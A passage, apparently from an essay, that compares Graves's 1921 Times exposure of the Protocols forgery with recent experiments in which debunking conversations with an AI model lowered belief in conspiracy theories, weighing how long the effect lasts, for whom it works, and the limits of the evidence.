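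### How long the effect lasts, and for whom

Rabb and colleagues contacted their participants again after 35 to 44 days, and 896 replied. Among those who had talked to the debunking model, average belief had fallen from 82.3 before the conversation to 67.4 just after it, and was 70.3 at the follow-up. Most of the fall had lasted, but people in the comparison groups had also become less sure of their theories in the meantime. Allowing for this, the researchers estimate that 49 per cent of the original effect remained, or about 6 points.

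Right after the conversation, the average participant still thought their theory was more likely true than false. In Costello and colleagues' second experiment, 23.1 per cent of the people who had leaned towards believing their theory leaned against it after the conversation, compared with 1.5 per cent after an unrelated one.

The conversation about antisemitic theories worked somewhat less well on the people who believed most of them and on those who liked Jews least. It did not change how favourably participants as a whole saw Jews. Among the 266 who saw Jews unfavourably at the start, ratings rose 7.3 points more after this conversation than after the unrelated one, but a direct comparison a month later found no significant difference between the groups.

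Some participants may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Rabb and colleagues reject this explanation because the bare message made the purpose of the study just as plain and had little effect. Their argument is good, but several rounds of rebuttals from a model put more pressure on people than one message does. The ADL (2025), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, supported the research. The researchers registered their main predictions before collecting the data, which limits how much anyone's hopes could influence the result.

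### One document over a century, many people over a month

The effect of Graves's articles on belief in the Protocols is hard to measure because there is no control group. Britain's leading newspapers dropped the text after 1921 while German publishers kept printing it, but the two countries differed in so many other ways that the contrast is weak evidence of the articles' effect. The surviving evidence also overrepresents believers, who left editions, speeches and television series, whereas readers who stopped believing after reading *The Times* in August 1921 left no record.

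The experiments have control groups, but their participants were paid to take part and agreed to discuss their beliefs, and the researchers followed them for two months at most. None of the studies included a publisher who knew a text was false and printed it anyway.

A correction can also change readers' minds without making a theory much less popular. In Costello and colleagues' second experiment, the conversation moved about 22 more believers in every 100 to the other side of the scale than an unrelated conversation did. If an equally effective correction reached one believer in ten, about 22 of every 1,000 believers would change sides. A new edition or a popular television series could easily win over that many new believers.

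Both the history and the experiments suggest that calling a text false does little without evidence. Wolf, Bernstein and others had called the Protocols a forgery before August 1921, but The Times changed its position only when it had the two books to compare. In the experiments, people changed their beliefs much more when they received evidence than when someone simply told them they were wrong. Graves's evidence was excellent, but it showed only where the text came from. It could persuade readers who believed in the plot because of the document, but was much less likely to persuade those who already believed in the plot and accepted the document for that reason.
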